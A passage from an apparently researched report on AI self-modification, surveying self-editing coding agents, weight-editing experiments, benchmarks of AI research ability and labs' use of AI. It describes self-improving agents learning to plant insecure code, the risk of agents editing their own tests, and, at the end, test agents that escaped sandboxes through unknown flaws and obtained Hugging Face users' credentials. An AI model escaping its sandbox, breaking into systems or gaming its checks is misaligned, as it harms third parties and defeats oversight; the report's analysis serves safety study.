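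### Early systems that changed themselves without proof

Ten years before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber had already proposed a neural network that could alter its own weights as it ran. Kazuki Irie and colleagues built a modern version in 2022. For each input, its weight matrix W produces an answer and also a rank-one change to itself:

W ← W + β(v − v̄)kᵀ

The number β and the lists v, v̄ and k all come from W, so the weights change with every forward pass. Gradient descent sets the starting values of W so that the later changes tend to help. Nothing checks each individual change as the network makes it, so all the testing happens during training.

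Also in 2022, Alex Sheng and Shankar Padmanabhan built a system that used a code-generating language model to modify its own source code, and reported that the changes could improve its performance. As language models became better at programming, more researchers used them to edit the code around a fixed model. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several such agents, including Gödel Agent, which changes its code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which makes new tools for itself during a task.

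### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a test. It starts from one simple coding agent, which consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model's weights never change. The agent rewrites only its scaffold, in cycles like this one:

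1. The software picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favors agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The system examines logs of the parent's attempts at test problems and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and implements it in a copy of its own code. This copy is the child.
4. The child attempts ten problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real repair jobs in Python software. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two goes on to a total of 200.
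5. The child joins the archive if it works, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human programmer might have made many of the same changes. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single passage of text, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

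The system could keep building on an agent that scored lower than its parent, and two such agents, from cycles 4 and 56, were ancestors of the best one. A Gödel machine would not have made either change unless it could prove that the change would lead to improvements later. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the archive, so that each agent could build only on the latest working version, the system did worse.

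The improvements carried over to a different model and a different benchmark. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 problems and the evolved scaffold solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used during its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

The price of doing without proof is a great many tests. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, put the cost of such searches at up to $22,000 or more. They replaced many of the tests with a language model that reads the code of two agents and picks the better one, without seeing any test problems or results. If each agent i has a strength θᵢ, they assume that

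P(the judge prefers i to j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

and estimate the strengths from all the comparisons. One comparison costs about 4 cents, while a test on 50 Polyglot problems costs about $6. The system still runs tests, but on the most promising agents first. In 30 steps and under five hours, it reached 35.1% on Polyglot for about $150.

The judge has to predict from the code whether a change will help, which requires some understanding of the scaffold. This prediction is much easier than the ones the 27-billion-weight Qwen model got wrong about its own layers, because scaffold code is readable text.

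### Editing the part that does the editing

The researchers wrote the code for the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, its rule for choosing parents and the step that turns logs into proposals, and the system cannot change any of these. The design also rests on the assumption that an agent that gets better at the test problems gets better at editing itself. This is plausible when both are programming tasks, but there would be no reason to expect an agent that learned to write better poetry to get better at changing its code.

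In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the part that does the task and the part that edits the code into one program, which can rewrite both. The editing part starts out very simple. It receives the location of the code, the results of earlier tests and the number of cycles left, and may change anything in the code. During the runs, it added a lasting memory and a way to track how well earlier versions had performed.

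On Polyglot, the system gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also improved at predicting the verdicts on research papers and at designing rewards for training robots, and the gains carried over to held-out tasks. The researchers then tested the evolved agents on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. Nearly all of the benefit of the transfer came from the evolved editing part rather than the evolved task part. This suggests that the system had learned something general about improving agents.

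Even here, the main experiments left the model's weights, the tests and the choice of parents fixed, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Preventing the agent from editing the tests makes sense, because otherwise it could raise its score without getting better at anything.

### Whether a better agent is also a better editor

Zhang and Li left open whether their edited models had become better editors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this for scaffolds. When the original agent made every edit, the scores rose at first but soon levelled off, and the full system's scores overtook them.

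Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) found a smaller effect in *SelfSearch*. Each agent edits itself by studying records of earlier editing sessions, including failed commands and repairs, and improving the tools that would have helped. It uses no test scores. After ten generations, two agents based on DeepSeek models solved an average of 86.7% of 120 SWE-bench problems, up from 81.7%. When the original agent did all the editing, the average was 83.8%. With OpenAI models, the average was 76.2% when the agents edited themselves and 74.6% when the original agent did all the editing. The gaps between the two methods are two to four problems out of 120, so they are weak evidence that the evolved agents were better editors.

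A test score is a poor guide to how well an agent will edit its own code. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that agents with high scores on programming problems did not reliably have the most potential for further improvement. Their system therefore judges an agent by the results of all its descendants as well as its own. This measures the ability that recursive self-improvement depends on, but only after the descendants have been created.

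### Changing the weights through training data

A system that learns by testing can also change its weights without being able to read them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, SEAL. Given a passage of text, the model writes a list of statements that follow from it. A short training run on this list changes the model's weights, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

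A second, outer loop teaches the model to write better material. The model writes several lists for each passage, and the software trains a separate copy of the model on each list. Each copy's score shows how useful its list was, and the software then trains the model on the lists that worked best. This training raised the share of questions answered correctly from 33.5% to 47.0%. The material also worked better than material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

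In another experiment, a Llama model with 1 billion weights chose how to vary the examples of a visual puzzle and which settings to use for training on them. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% without the second loop, though a configuration designed by people still did better. Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on only eight puzzles, and picked ones they knew such a model could solve with the right settings.

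The model only needs to learn which notes tend to produce a good student, and it can do that without knowing what any weight does, much as a teacher can without knowing neuroscience.

### A system that could change both scaffold and weights

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) let a model choose between these methods. Qwen3.8-27B began with a bare scaffold and had ten rounds of up to three hours each. In every round it could rewrite the scaffold, train its own weights, or do both. Each new version the software accepted took over the next round. The software checked only that a new version ran, not that it was better, and it hid the benchmarks in most runs, so the model had to make up its own tests.

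The table gives the final scores from the four runs without benchmark feedback. GPQA Diamond consists of hard science questions, AIME of competition math problems, SimpleQA of short factual questions, and Terminal-Bench of practical computer tasks.

| Goal given to the model | Weights changed | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | SimpleQA | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | – | 65.2% | 53.3% | 82.0% | 12.4% |
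| Improve in any direction | No | 73.2% | 56.7% | 77.2% | 9.0% |
| Better reasoning | Yes | 69.2% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 6.7% |
| Better use of tools | No | 70.2% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 14.6% |
| Better use of knowledge | Yes | 53.0% | 66.7% | 88.0% | 5.6% |

When free to choose its own direction, the model gained eight points in science by changing its scaffold alone. Its 3.3-point gain in mathematics amounts to only three more correct answers out of 90, since AIME has 30 problems and the model attempted each three times. In the same run, the model lost 4.8 points on factual questions and 3.4 on computer tasks, despite instructions to avoid "regressions in its existing capabilities".

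The knowledge run came closest to recursive self-improvement. The model first changed its scaffold, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The changed system then wrote 48 training examples and trained its weights on them, and the score rose to 88.0%. But by the end the system had lost 12.2 points on the science questions. Qu and colleagues also did not have the original system continue the work for comparison, so the second gain doesn't show that the changed system was a better researcher than the original.

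In another run, Qu and colleagues told the model to improve on SimpleQA and let it ask for its score. The model ended at 65.6%, well below its starting score. Access to a test helps little if nothing makes the system discard a version that fails it. The paired tests that Fan and colleagues required before accepting a weight edit would probably have caught a drop that large.

### What tests miss

A system that keeps whichever changes score best on a test will keep some partly because they suit that particular test. In the Polyglot run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the score rose by 24.0 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 problems used during the search, but by 16.5 points on the full benchmark of 225. Fu and colleagues saw a similar drop with a Qwen model, from 38% on their 50 problems to 31.1% on all 225. Much of the gain was therefore real, but it was smaller than the search results alone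 would suggest.

Part of the gap is luck. If an agent solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

For a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points on 60 problems and 3.5 on 200. Picking the best of 80 agents favours those that scored well by luck, as picking the best of eight edits did for Zhang and Li. Small losses are as hard to judge as small gains. One agent in *SelfSearch* fell from 68.3% to 66.7% on a set of problems in other programming languages, a difference of one problem in 60.

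The choice of test problems matters even more when the reported gain is very large. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by evolving its scaffold. Their agents learn from comparisons, such as how an agent from another line of descent handled the same problem. The method extends the Huxley-Gödel Machine. According to Fu and colleagues, that earlier system draws its test problems from the full benchmark, so a final score on the benchmark includes problems that may have shaped the agent. Liu and colleagues also report gains on benchmarks that the search did not use, which are better evidence of general improvement.

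More tests would reveal more of the regressions that Qu and colleagues found, but a general-purpose model can do far more things than anyone can test after every edit. A proof would not automatically protect the untested abilities either, because a Gödel machine protects only what its utility function covers. Both methods therefore protect only the abilities that someone thought to include.

A test can also teach a system something harmful. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, could pass a hidden flaw to every later version of itself, even when the new version's source code was clean. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) asked whether something similar could happen to coding agents that rewrite themselves. They built test problems that an agent could pass only by writing insecure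 code, and let three agents, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, improve themselves on these problems.

Some of the agents wrote the bad habit into their own tools or instructions, then produced insecure code on ordinary tasks that didn't call for it. The habit often survived further rounds of self-improvement on clean problems, and sometimes on problems about security. This is unsurprising, because insecure code can pass ordinary tests.

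The attack failed on the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which is instructed to make general improvements and discouraged from making fixes for particular problems. It succeeded only after Roesner and Kohno changed those instructions. The attack worked on Hyperagents without such a change.

Proof may be more useful for ruling out flaws of this kind than for measuring improvement. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof that certain properties of the system still hold. Proving that an edit leaves a particular security check in place is far easier than proving that it raises expected utility, and testing could still show whether the edit is any good. However, the proof would cover only the scaffold, not the output of the language model inside it.

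## How much ability each kind of self-modification takes

A system that can test its changes can improve itself while understanding very little of its own design. How much it needs to understand depends on what it is changing and on how many resources each test takes.

### Seven steps, from copying to training a successor

The table lists seven steps in rough order of difficulty. Copying changes nothing by itself, but it lets a system test the other changes on a copy without risking the original. Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on chosen examples. The last column gives the weakest system known to have taken each step, though a weaker one might manage with more help.

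| Step | What the system has to know | What it has to test | Computing cost | Weakest system shown to have done it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy itself | Where its files are, or a template of its own text | That the copy runs | Seconds or minutes | A quine of 40 characters |
| Edit its prompt or memory | Which notes will help later | Later answers, with and without the notes | A few runs of the model | Any language model whose scaffold saves its notes |
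| Edit its scaffold | How to program | Scores on sample tasks | About $150 to $22,000 for a full search | A code-generating model from 2022 |
| Fine-tune itself | Which examples and settings tend to help | Retrained copies, on new questions | A short training run per attempt | A Llama model with 1 billion weights |
| Edit its weights directly | Roughly which weights contribute to a fault | Edited and unedited copies, on the same problems | Up to about 10,000 test answers per session | A Qwen model with 27 billion weights |
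| Invent a better learning algorithm | Why the present one falls short, unless tests are very cheap | Whole training runs | Hours on one processor for a small model, far more for a large one | Simple search programs, on small problems |
| Train a stronger successor | Most of the above, and how to run a very large project | The successor's abilities across many tasks | Tens of millions of dollars or more for a leading model | None without human staff |

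A model needs almost no ability to save a note, but the note can do harm. A model that reasons at length does something similar within a single task, because it adds text to its own prompt and then reads it. The small Qwen model that Astra repaired often got stuck while reasoning this way, and it did better in Syed's tests with long reasoning switched off.

The Llama model is far smaller than the models behind most self-improving coding agents, even though fine-tuning comes after scaffold editing in the table. A small model was enough because the researchers' software did all the training and scoring, so the model only had to learn which suggestions tend to succeed.

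A system can make up for poor understanding with more tests, as long as it can afford them. Suppose that a fraction q of its proposed changes are real improvements, and that each test costs c. On average it needs 1/q tests to find an improvement, so

expected cost = c / q

A system that understands its own design better will have a larger share of good ideas, so it will need fewer tests to find one. Testing a coding agent on 50 Polyglot problems costs about $6, so a system with one good idea in a hundred would spend about $600 on average to find one. If each test were a training run costing $10 million, the same system would spend $1 billion. Researchers reduce the cost of testing by trying ideas on small models first, but an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

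Programs with no knowledge of machine learning have invented learning algorithms when each test took little enough computation. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning algorithms from basic operations, and a later search that discovered Lion, a rule for updating weights. Both searches tried short programs on small, quick training tasks. Neither was self-modification, because the search program stayed the same whatever it found.

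### Whether self-improvement has a threshold

Two older arguments hold that there is a threshold of ability or complexity below which machines cannot improve on themselves.

Von Neumann concluded in the late 1940s that there is a critical level of complexity below which machines can build only simpler machines, and above which they can build equally complex or more complex ones. He observed that a machine that makes things is normally more complicated than its products, because it has to contain a plan of the product in some form and the equipment to carry out the plan. A line of machines that followed this pattern would get simpler with every generation. Living things don't follow it, since they have offspring as complex as themselves, and evolution has produced more complex ones.

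His self-copying machine shows how to get past that level. If someone adds the plan of an extra part to the blueprint, the constructor builds the part and the copier passes on the new blueprint, so all later generations have it too. The level is low for software. A 40-character quine can reproduce itself, and a slightly longer program can print a program longer than itself.

A longer program is not necessarily a more complex one, however. One way to measure the complexity of a text x is by K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints it. If a program p reads some data d and prints x, then p and d together are one way of producing x, so

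K(x) ≤ length of p + length of d + a small overhead

A program that reads no data therefore can't print anything much more complex than itself, however long it runs. The extra complexity has to come from outside. In evolution it comes from random mutations and the environment that selects among them, and in machine learning it comes from training data and test results. This is how a fairly short training program can produce 27 billion weights. A language model with access to data and a computer is well past von Neumann's threshold, which means only that it can build something more complex than itself, and the result may well be worse than the original model.

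Good's argument requires much more ability, since it starts from a machine that is better than every human at designing machines. Its weak point is that it compares the machine with individual humans, whereas thousands of people built today's models over many years with the help of powerful computers. A machine that is better than any one of them may still be worse than all of them together, at least until someone runs thousands of copies of it.

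Nor does the argument establish how large the improvement will be. Suppose the first round of self-improvement brings a gain g, and every later round brings r times the gain of the round before. The total is

g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r) if r is less than 1

and it grows without limit if r is 1 or more. Yampolskiy's imaginary optimiser gained 20% in speed and then 3%, so r is 0.15 and the gains add up to about 23.5%. In Zhang and Li's five generations of weight edits, the gains were uneven but mostly much smaller than the first, which also suggests a value below 1. For runaway improvement, the threshold that matters is r = 1, and a system could be better than its designers and still be below it. The value of r may also change over time, for instance if the easy improvements run out.

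A system can also improve itself without meeting Good's condition. The models that raised their own scores by editing scaffolds and weights were much worse than their designers at designing AI. They still found improvements because designers leave many details unoptimized and no person chooses the individual weights.

### Whether seed AI carries over to deep learning

Some sceptics think the case for seed AI fails for trained networks in particular, for two main reasons. Networks are not modular, so a network that inspected itself would have trouble finding a part to improve. New versions are also expensive. A programmer can change a function and run the new program within seconds, but someone who changes how a leading model learns has to pay for another training run to find out whether the change worked. Self-improvement would then look much like ordinary AI development, with each step costing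 a lot of money. On this view, AI would become dangerous in other ways long before it could take apart and redesign its own network.

The usual reply is that the sceptics have misidentified the source code. Programmers usually edit readable source code, which a compiler translates into the machine code that a computer runs. In deep learning, the source code is the code that defines the architecture, collects the data, and trains and runs the network, and the weights correspond to the compiled program. A model that can program can work on all of that code without understanding the weights.

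This largely answers the objection about modularity, but the comparison with a compiler has limits. Compiling takes little computation, and a programmer can usually tell from the source code what the compiled program will do. Nobody can read a training program and its data and predict which problems the finished model will solve. The objection about cost therefore still applies to changes in how a model learns, but much less to scaffold edits, short fine-tuning runs and direct weight edits, which have produced quicker but more limited gains.

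The sceptics also doubt that better source code would gain very much. In many experiments, a model's error L falls with the amount of computation C used in training roughly as

L = A · C^(−α)

where A and α are constants. An algorithm that uses computation k times as efficiently has the same effect as k times as much computation. If α is 0.05, for illustration, a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the error by only 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much computation. The better algorithm moves the model further along the curve, but the curve still flattens.

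However, people learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. Much more efficient ways of learning are therefore possible, and they might follow a different curve. Also, the formula describes prediction error, and an 11% drop in that error could greatly change what a model can do or barely affect it.

Chi and colleagues also argue for looking for improvements in the learning algorithm in particular, because every later training run can use them, including the run that produces the next AI researcher. Faster code eventually reaches the limits of the chips, and the supply of human text to train on is limited. Their example of a better algorithm is Adam, a widely used method of updating weights. Even if large gains are possible, present models may not be able to find them, and Chi and colleagues built their benchmark to measure whether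 they can.

### Whether a network would break its own ability to change

Another objection is that a network able to rewrite all of its weights would eventually make a change that destroyed its ability to make further changes. An undo function would not help, because a bad edit could also destroy the network's ability to use it. A network that avoided risky edits would miss many improvements and search too slowly to be a threat.

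Edits this bad do happen. Qwen's 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit to its own weights that left the edited version writing only garbled text, and that version could not have repaired itself. If each edit has a probability p of doing fatal damage, the chance of surviving n edits is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, a network that edited itself directly would have a 13% chance of surviving 100 edits.

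But the argument assumes that the network has only one set of weights and makes every edit to it. A 54-gigabyte weight file is easy to copy. If the system tries each edit on a copy, and its tests miss 1% of the fatal edits, the risk per edit drops to 0.02% and the chance of surviving 100 edits rises to 98%. The undo function can also be an ordinary program outside the network that restores the old file whenever a new version fails a test. The network can then try risky edits, because a bad edit that the tests catch wastes only the effort of testing it.

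The tests have to cover the ability to make further changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine requires a new agent to show that it can still edit code. The software in *RSI-Env* checked only that a new version ran, so it accepted versions that had lost other abilities. Gradual losses are harder to catch, because most tests can't detect a drop of half a point per version, even though it adds up to ten points over twenty versions. A system that keeps its old versions can at least go back to one when the loss is detected.

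The objection is stronger for a system that cannot work on copies of itself, such as a network that changes its weights with every input. It also applies if the system can rewrite the program that restores the backups.

### Whether current agents can improve a learning algorithm

AI4AI-Bench (Chi et al., August 2026) consists of ten collections of research code, each of which trains or alters a model by a different method. The methods include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. An AI agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 processor to improve each method. It can read and change the code, start training runs, and check its progress any number of times on a practice measure that takes little compute.

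When the time is up, the agent submits only its code, so it cannot pass on weights it has already trained. The researchers run this code from the start for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with an evaluation the agent could not use. They also run the original code under the same conditions. Any difference in the results should come from the agent's changes, apart from chance variation between runs.

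The ten tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert them all to one scale. A model with no useful information scores 0, the supplied algorithm scores 0.1 and the optimum scores 1. For a result x that beats the supplied algorithm's result b,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (x − b) / (x* − b)

where x* is the best possible result. In the pruning task, for example, the measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. The supplied method gives 53.4, and one agent brought this down to 16.2. The scale uses the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from 3.98 to 2.79. The optimum is 0, so the agent covered 30% of the distance and scored 0.37.

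Chi and colleagues tested six models with their scaffolds at various levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 290 attempts. The mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250, and GPT-5.6 Luna did worst, with 0.117. In 124 attempts the score was below 0.1, which means the agent made the method worse or submitted nothing usable.

These scores look worse than they are because the optimum is often unattainable. A perplexity of 1, for instance, would require a model to predict every token with certainty. Without a comparison with human experts, it is also unclear how far agents scoring 0.250 are from a good researcher. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

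Chi and colleagues had a language model classify the changes that agents made in 263 submissions. In 141 of them, the agent left the way the model learns alone and changed only such things as the length of training, the learning rate (the size of each training step), which saved version to keep, or how many weights to train. The other 122 changed the measure of error, the signal the model learned from, the rule for updating weights, or the data, and averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Part of this gap arises because stronger models attempted such changes more often.

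The share of agents that changed the learning method rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 64% at the highest, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. So a lack of ability was probably not the only reason the other agents didn't change it.

In one task, a small Qwen model learns to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. A model trained with the supplied reinforcement learning method solved 17% of the puzzles. Several agents instead generated many puzzles, worked out the best move at each step and trained the model to imitate those moves. Their models solved every puzzle in the test. This was a clever choice, but it depended on a program that could solve the puzzles, and nobody has such a program for most of what people want a better language model to do. Without this task, the gap between the two groups of submissions narrows to 0.182 versus 0.128.

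The best pruning result came from an agent that diagnosed its own mistake. Its first attempt gave a perplexity of 572. The agent found that its code had overwritten the input to the first layer, so the pruning step was reading values from the last layer. It fixed the fault, added a round of retraining after pruning and reached a perplexity of about 13. A seed AI would need to reason from cause to remedy in this way, but Chi and colleagues found such reasoning in only a few submissions.

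Matching a new human discovery was even harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agents achieved 15% of its gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The evaluation covered only one technique, so it gives only a rough idea of how agents would do on others.

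In both evaluations, the agents were improving other models, most of them much smaller than the agents themselves. An agent that found a better algorithm for its own kind of model would still need someone to pay for a training run that used it.

### AI's share in building the next model

AI companies do pay for such runs, and AI already does part of the research behind them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the October estimate was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

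An agent that often succeeds at separate tasks may still rarely finish a whole project. If a project needed five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, an agent would complete about one project in fifty without help. Retries and automatic checks would improve the odds. But people also have to choose the tasks, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

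The amount of work agents do has grown faster than the evidence of what it achieves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor in OpenAI's research organization. As late as June 2026, agents there had done less work than people. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

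A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones. That is a much weaker condition than a series of systems in which each is better than the last at making further improvements, so his statement conflicts less with the October report than it seems to.

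Counts of code are a poor measure of research speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the company's output in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day as before, and acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A post by Thomas Kwa prompted a discussion of what the figure implies. Suppose that researchers used to spend a share s of their time on coding, and that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could finish at most

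1 / (1 − s)

times as many projects. If s was one half, the limit is two, and the amount of code could only double as well. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers are now writing code they would not have bothered with before, some of it for ideas that lead nowhere.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure the effect from outside. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported fast progress in public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that this progress was getting harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information from Anthropic. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted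 in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what it meant.

In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of how employees used the company's models was little help in judging the overall risk. The sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much AI automates real research, and propose that companies track the automation and its effects directly.

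Whether a company's research counts as self-modification depends on what one treats as the system. If the system is the model, the research does not count, because a model that helps write the training code for its successor keeps its own weights, and the successor may share neither its weights nor its architecture. If the system is the whole company, including its staff, models and computers, it does modify itself, but so does a chip maker that designs new chips on computers containing its old ones. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes a similar split between observers who see the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming and those who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

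A more useful test is whether the improvement would continue without the staff. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that the industry had not reached that point and that people still chose the research goals. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research literature and finds that some systems have improved the way they produce later changes, but only in limited settings. By this test, the work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is AI-assisted research, and no model there has been shown to redesign itself. That research could still speed up a great deal before any model passed the test, because a company only needs to automate its staff's slowest work.

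## Whether attacking other systems requires the ability to rewrite oneself

No one has shown that an AI model can redesign itself, but in 2026 several models broke into the computers of real organisations. The break-ins bear on an argument about the order in which dangerous abilities might arrive:

1. Attacking a computer system is a skill at understanding that system, well enough to make it do something its owner did not permit.
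2. This skill does not include understanding one's own weights.
3. So an AI may be able to attack other systems without being able to understand and rewrite itself.

If this is right, a model's poor understanding of its own weights is no reason to think that other people's computers are safe from it.

### Soares's version of the argument

Soares and Bensinger made a similar argument about nanotechnology in 2022, when they answered critics who asked why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked, had written so much about recursive self-improvement. They replied that the important conclusion had always been that a sufficiently capable AI would soon leave humans far behind, by one route or another, and not that someone would build a seed AI. They argued that if the first general AI had a complicated and messy mind, it might learn enough about nanotechnology to kill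 everyone before it could "crack" its own workings.

Their evidence that an AI can become highly capable without redesigning itself is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself and became better than any human. AlphaZero never worked out how its own network functioned. A human-written training program adjusted its weights as it played.

Soares and Bensinger leave open which ability would come first, and they still think it "entirely plausible" that the first general AIs could get a large boost from studying their own architecture. A reader's comment on the essay disputes their account of the history, pointing out that the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had itself intended to build a seed AI. That would mean the institute once expected self-understanding to come early, but it doesn't affect the argument that self-understanding could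 come late.

The argument is stronger for computer attacks than for nanotechnology. A model can try an attack on software and see the result within seconds, while nanotechnology would presumably require laboratories and slow physical experiments.

### Intruders who cannot rewrite themselves

Human intruders have broken into computers for decades without being able to edit their own brains, and most of them know very little about neurons. Practice does alter the connections between their brain cells, but they don't choose or understand those changes. Similarly, a model can get better at hacking through gradient descent without choosing or understanding the changes to its weights.

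A program can attack other systems without understanding anything. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and reached several thousand computers. Morris understood a few flaws in the software those computers ran and wrote the program to exploit them, and the program just followed its instructions.

The Morris worm attacked computers without any skill at understanding them, but it worked only on computers with the flaws Morris had picked. An attacker facing an unfamiliar system has to find the weaknesses itself, which requires some understanding of the system. So the claim that attacking a system takes skill at understanding it fails for the worm but holds for the kind of attacker people worry about with AI. The worm also strengthens the conclusion that an attacker needn't understand itself.

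The claim that hacking skill does not include self-understanding is more doubtful. Dray Agha of the security company Huntress, quoted in Live Science's *Why is AI going on a hacking spree?*, attributes the recent jump in hacking ability to models that can write code, use command-line tools and "iterate on [their] own failures". The models that edited neural network weights in November relied on the same abilities, so better general coding skill should improve both hacking and self-editing.

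Attacking other systems and rewriting oneself take nearly the same skill when the part being rewritten is the scaffold, which is ordinary software. An agent that can find mistakes in another program can probably find them in its own scaffold, if it has the files. The skills clearly differ only for weights, since someone who knows a great deal about web servers may not know what a direction in a hidden state is.

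The two abilities also appeared at around the same time. The earliest break-in that Anthropic has disclosed dates from January 2026, and Fan and colleagues reported a model improving its own weights in November. Both dates depend on when somebody gave a model the opportunity, so the true gap could be shorter or longer. Models have so far shown much more skill at attacking other systems than at modifying themselves. By July, OpenAI's agents could take control of a company's servers, while the model that Fan and colleagues studied could raise its own mathematics score by only a few points. But that model was much smaller than the leading ones, and nobody has published a test of how well a leading model edits itself.

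### Other people's software and one's own weights

The table compares the two targets for a model that has a computer and can write programs.

| | Another organisation's software | The model's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Manuals, often public source code, and lists of known flaws | Research on similar networks, but no record of what each weight does |
| Modularity | Parts with separate jobs and defined connections | A change to one matrix can affect every task |
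| Access | Only what the owner exposes, at first | Complete if somebody supplies the file, otherwise none |
| Speed of feedback | Often seconds | Minutes to hours, because small gains take many test answers to detect |
| Cost of failure | May alert the owner and close the way in | One spoiled copy |
| Defender | People and monitoring software that can respond | None on a private copy |

Human-written software is much easier to understand than a model's weights, but nobody is patching a copy of those weights or watching for failed attempts to change it. The model can therefore test as many edits to the copy as its resources allow. An intruder can also make many attempts on another system, but each one adds to the risk of discovery.

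An intruder, however, has an easier standard to meet than a model that edits its own weights. The intruder needs to find only one mistake and may not care what else it damages, whereas the model has to improve something without harming its other abilities.

An intruder that doesn't mind whom it attacks can also look for the weakest target. One of the models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application. Suppose that one system in 2,000 has a weakness simple enough for a particular model to use. The chance that a group of 9,000 contains at least one such system is

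1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A model that wants to improve itself has one target, and it is stuck with it however hard that target is to understand.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The break-ins that developers disclosed between July and September 2026 all began in tests of how well AI models can hack. In the most serious case, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task identifies a software flaw that the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag.

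The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it puts on its products. The agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used previously unknown flaws in this service to get onto the internet, where they found login details belonging to users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

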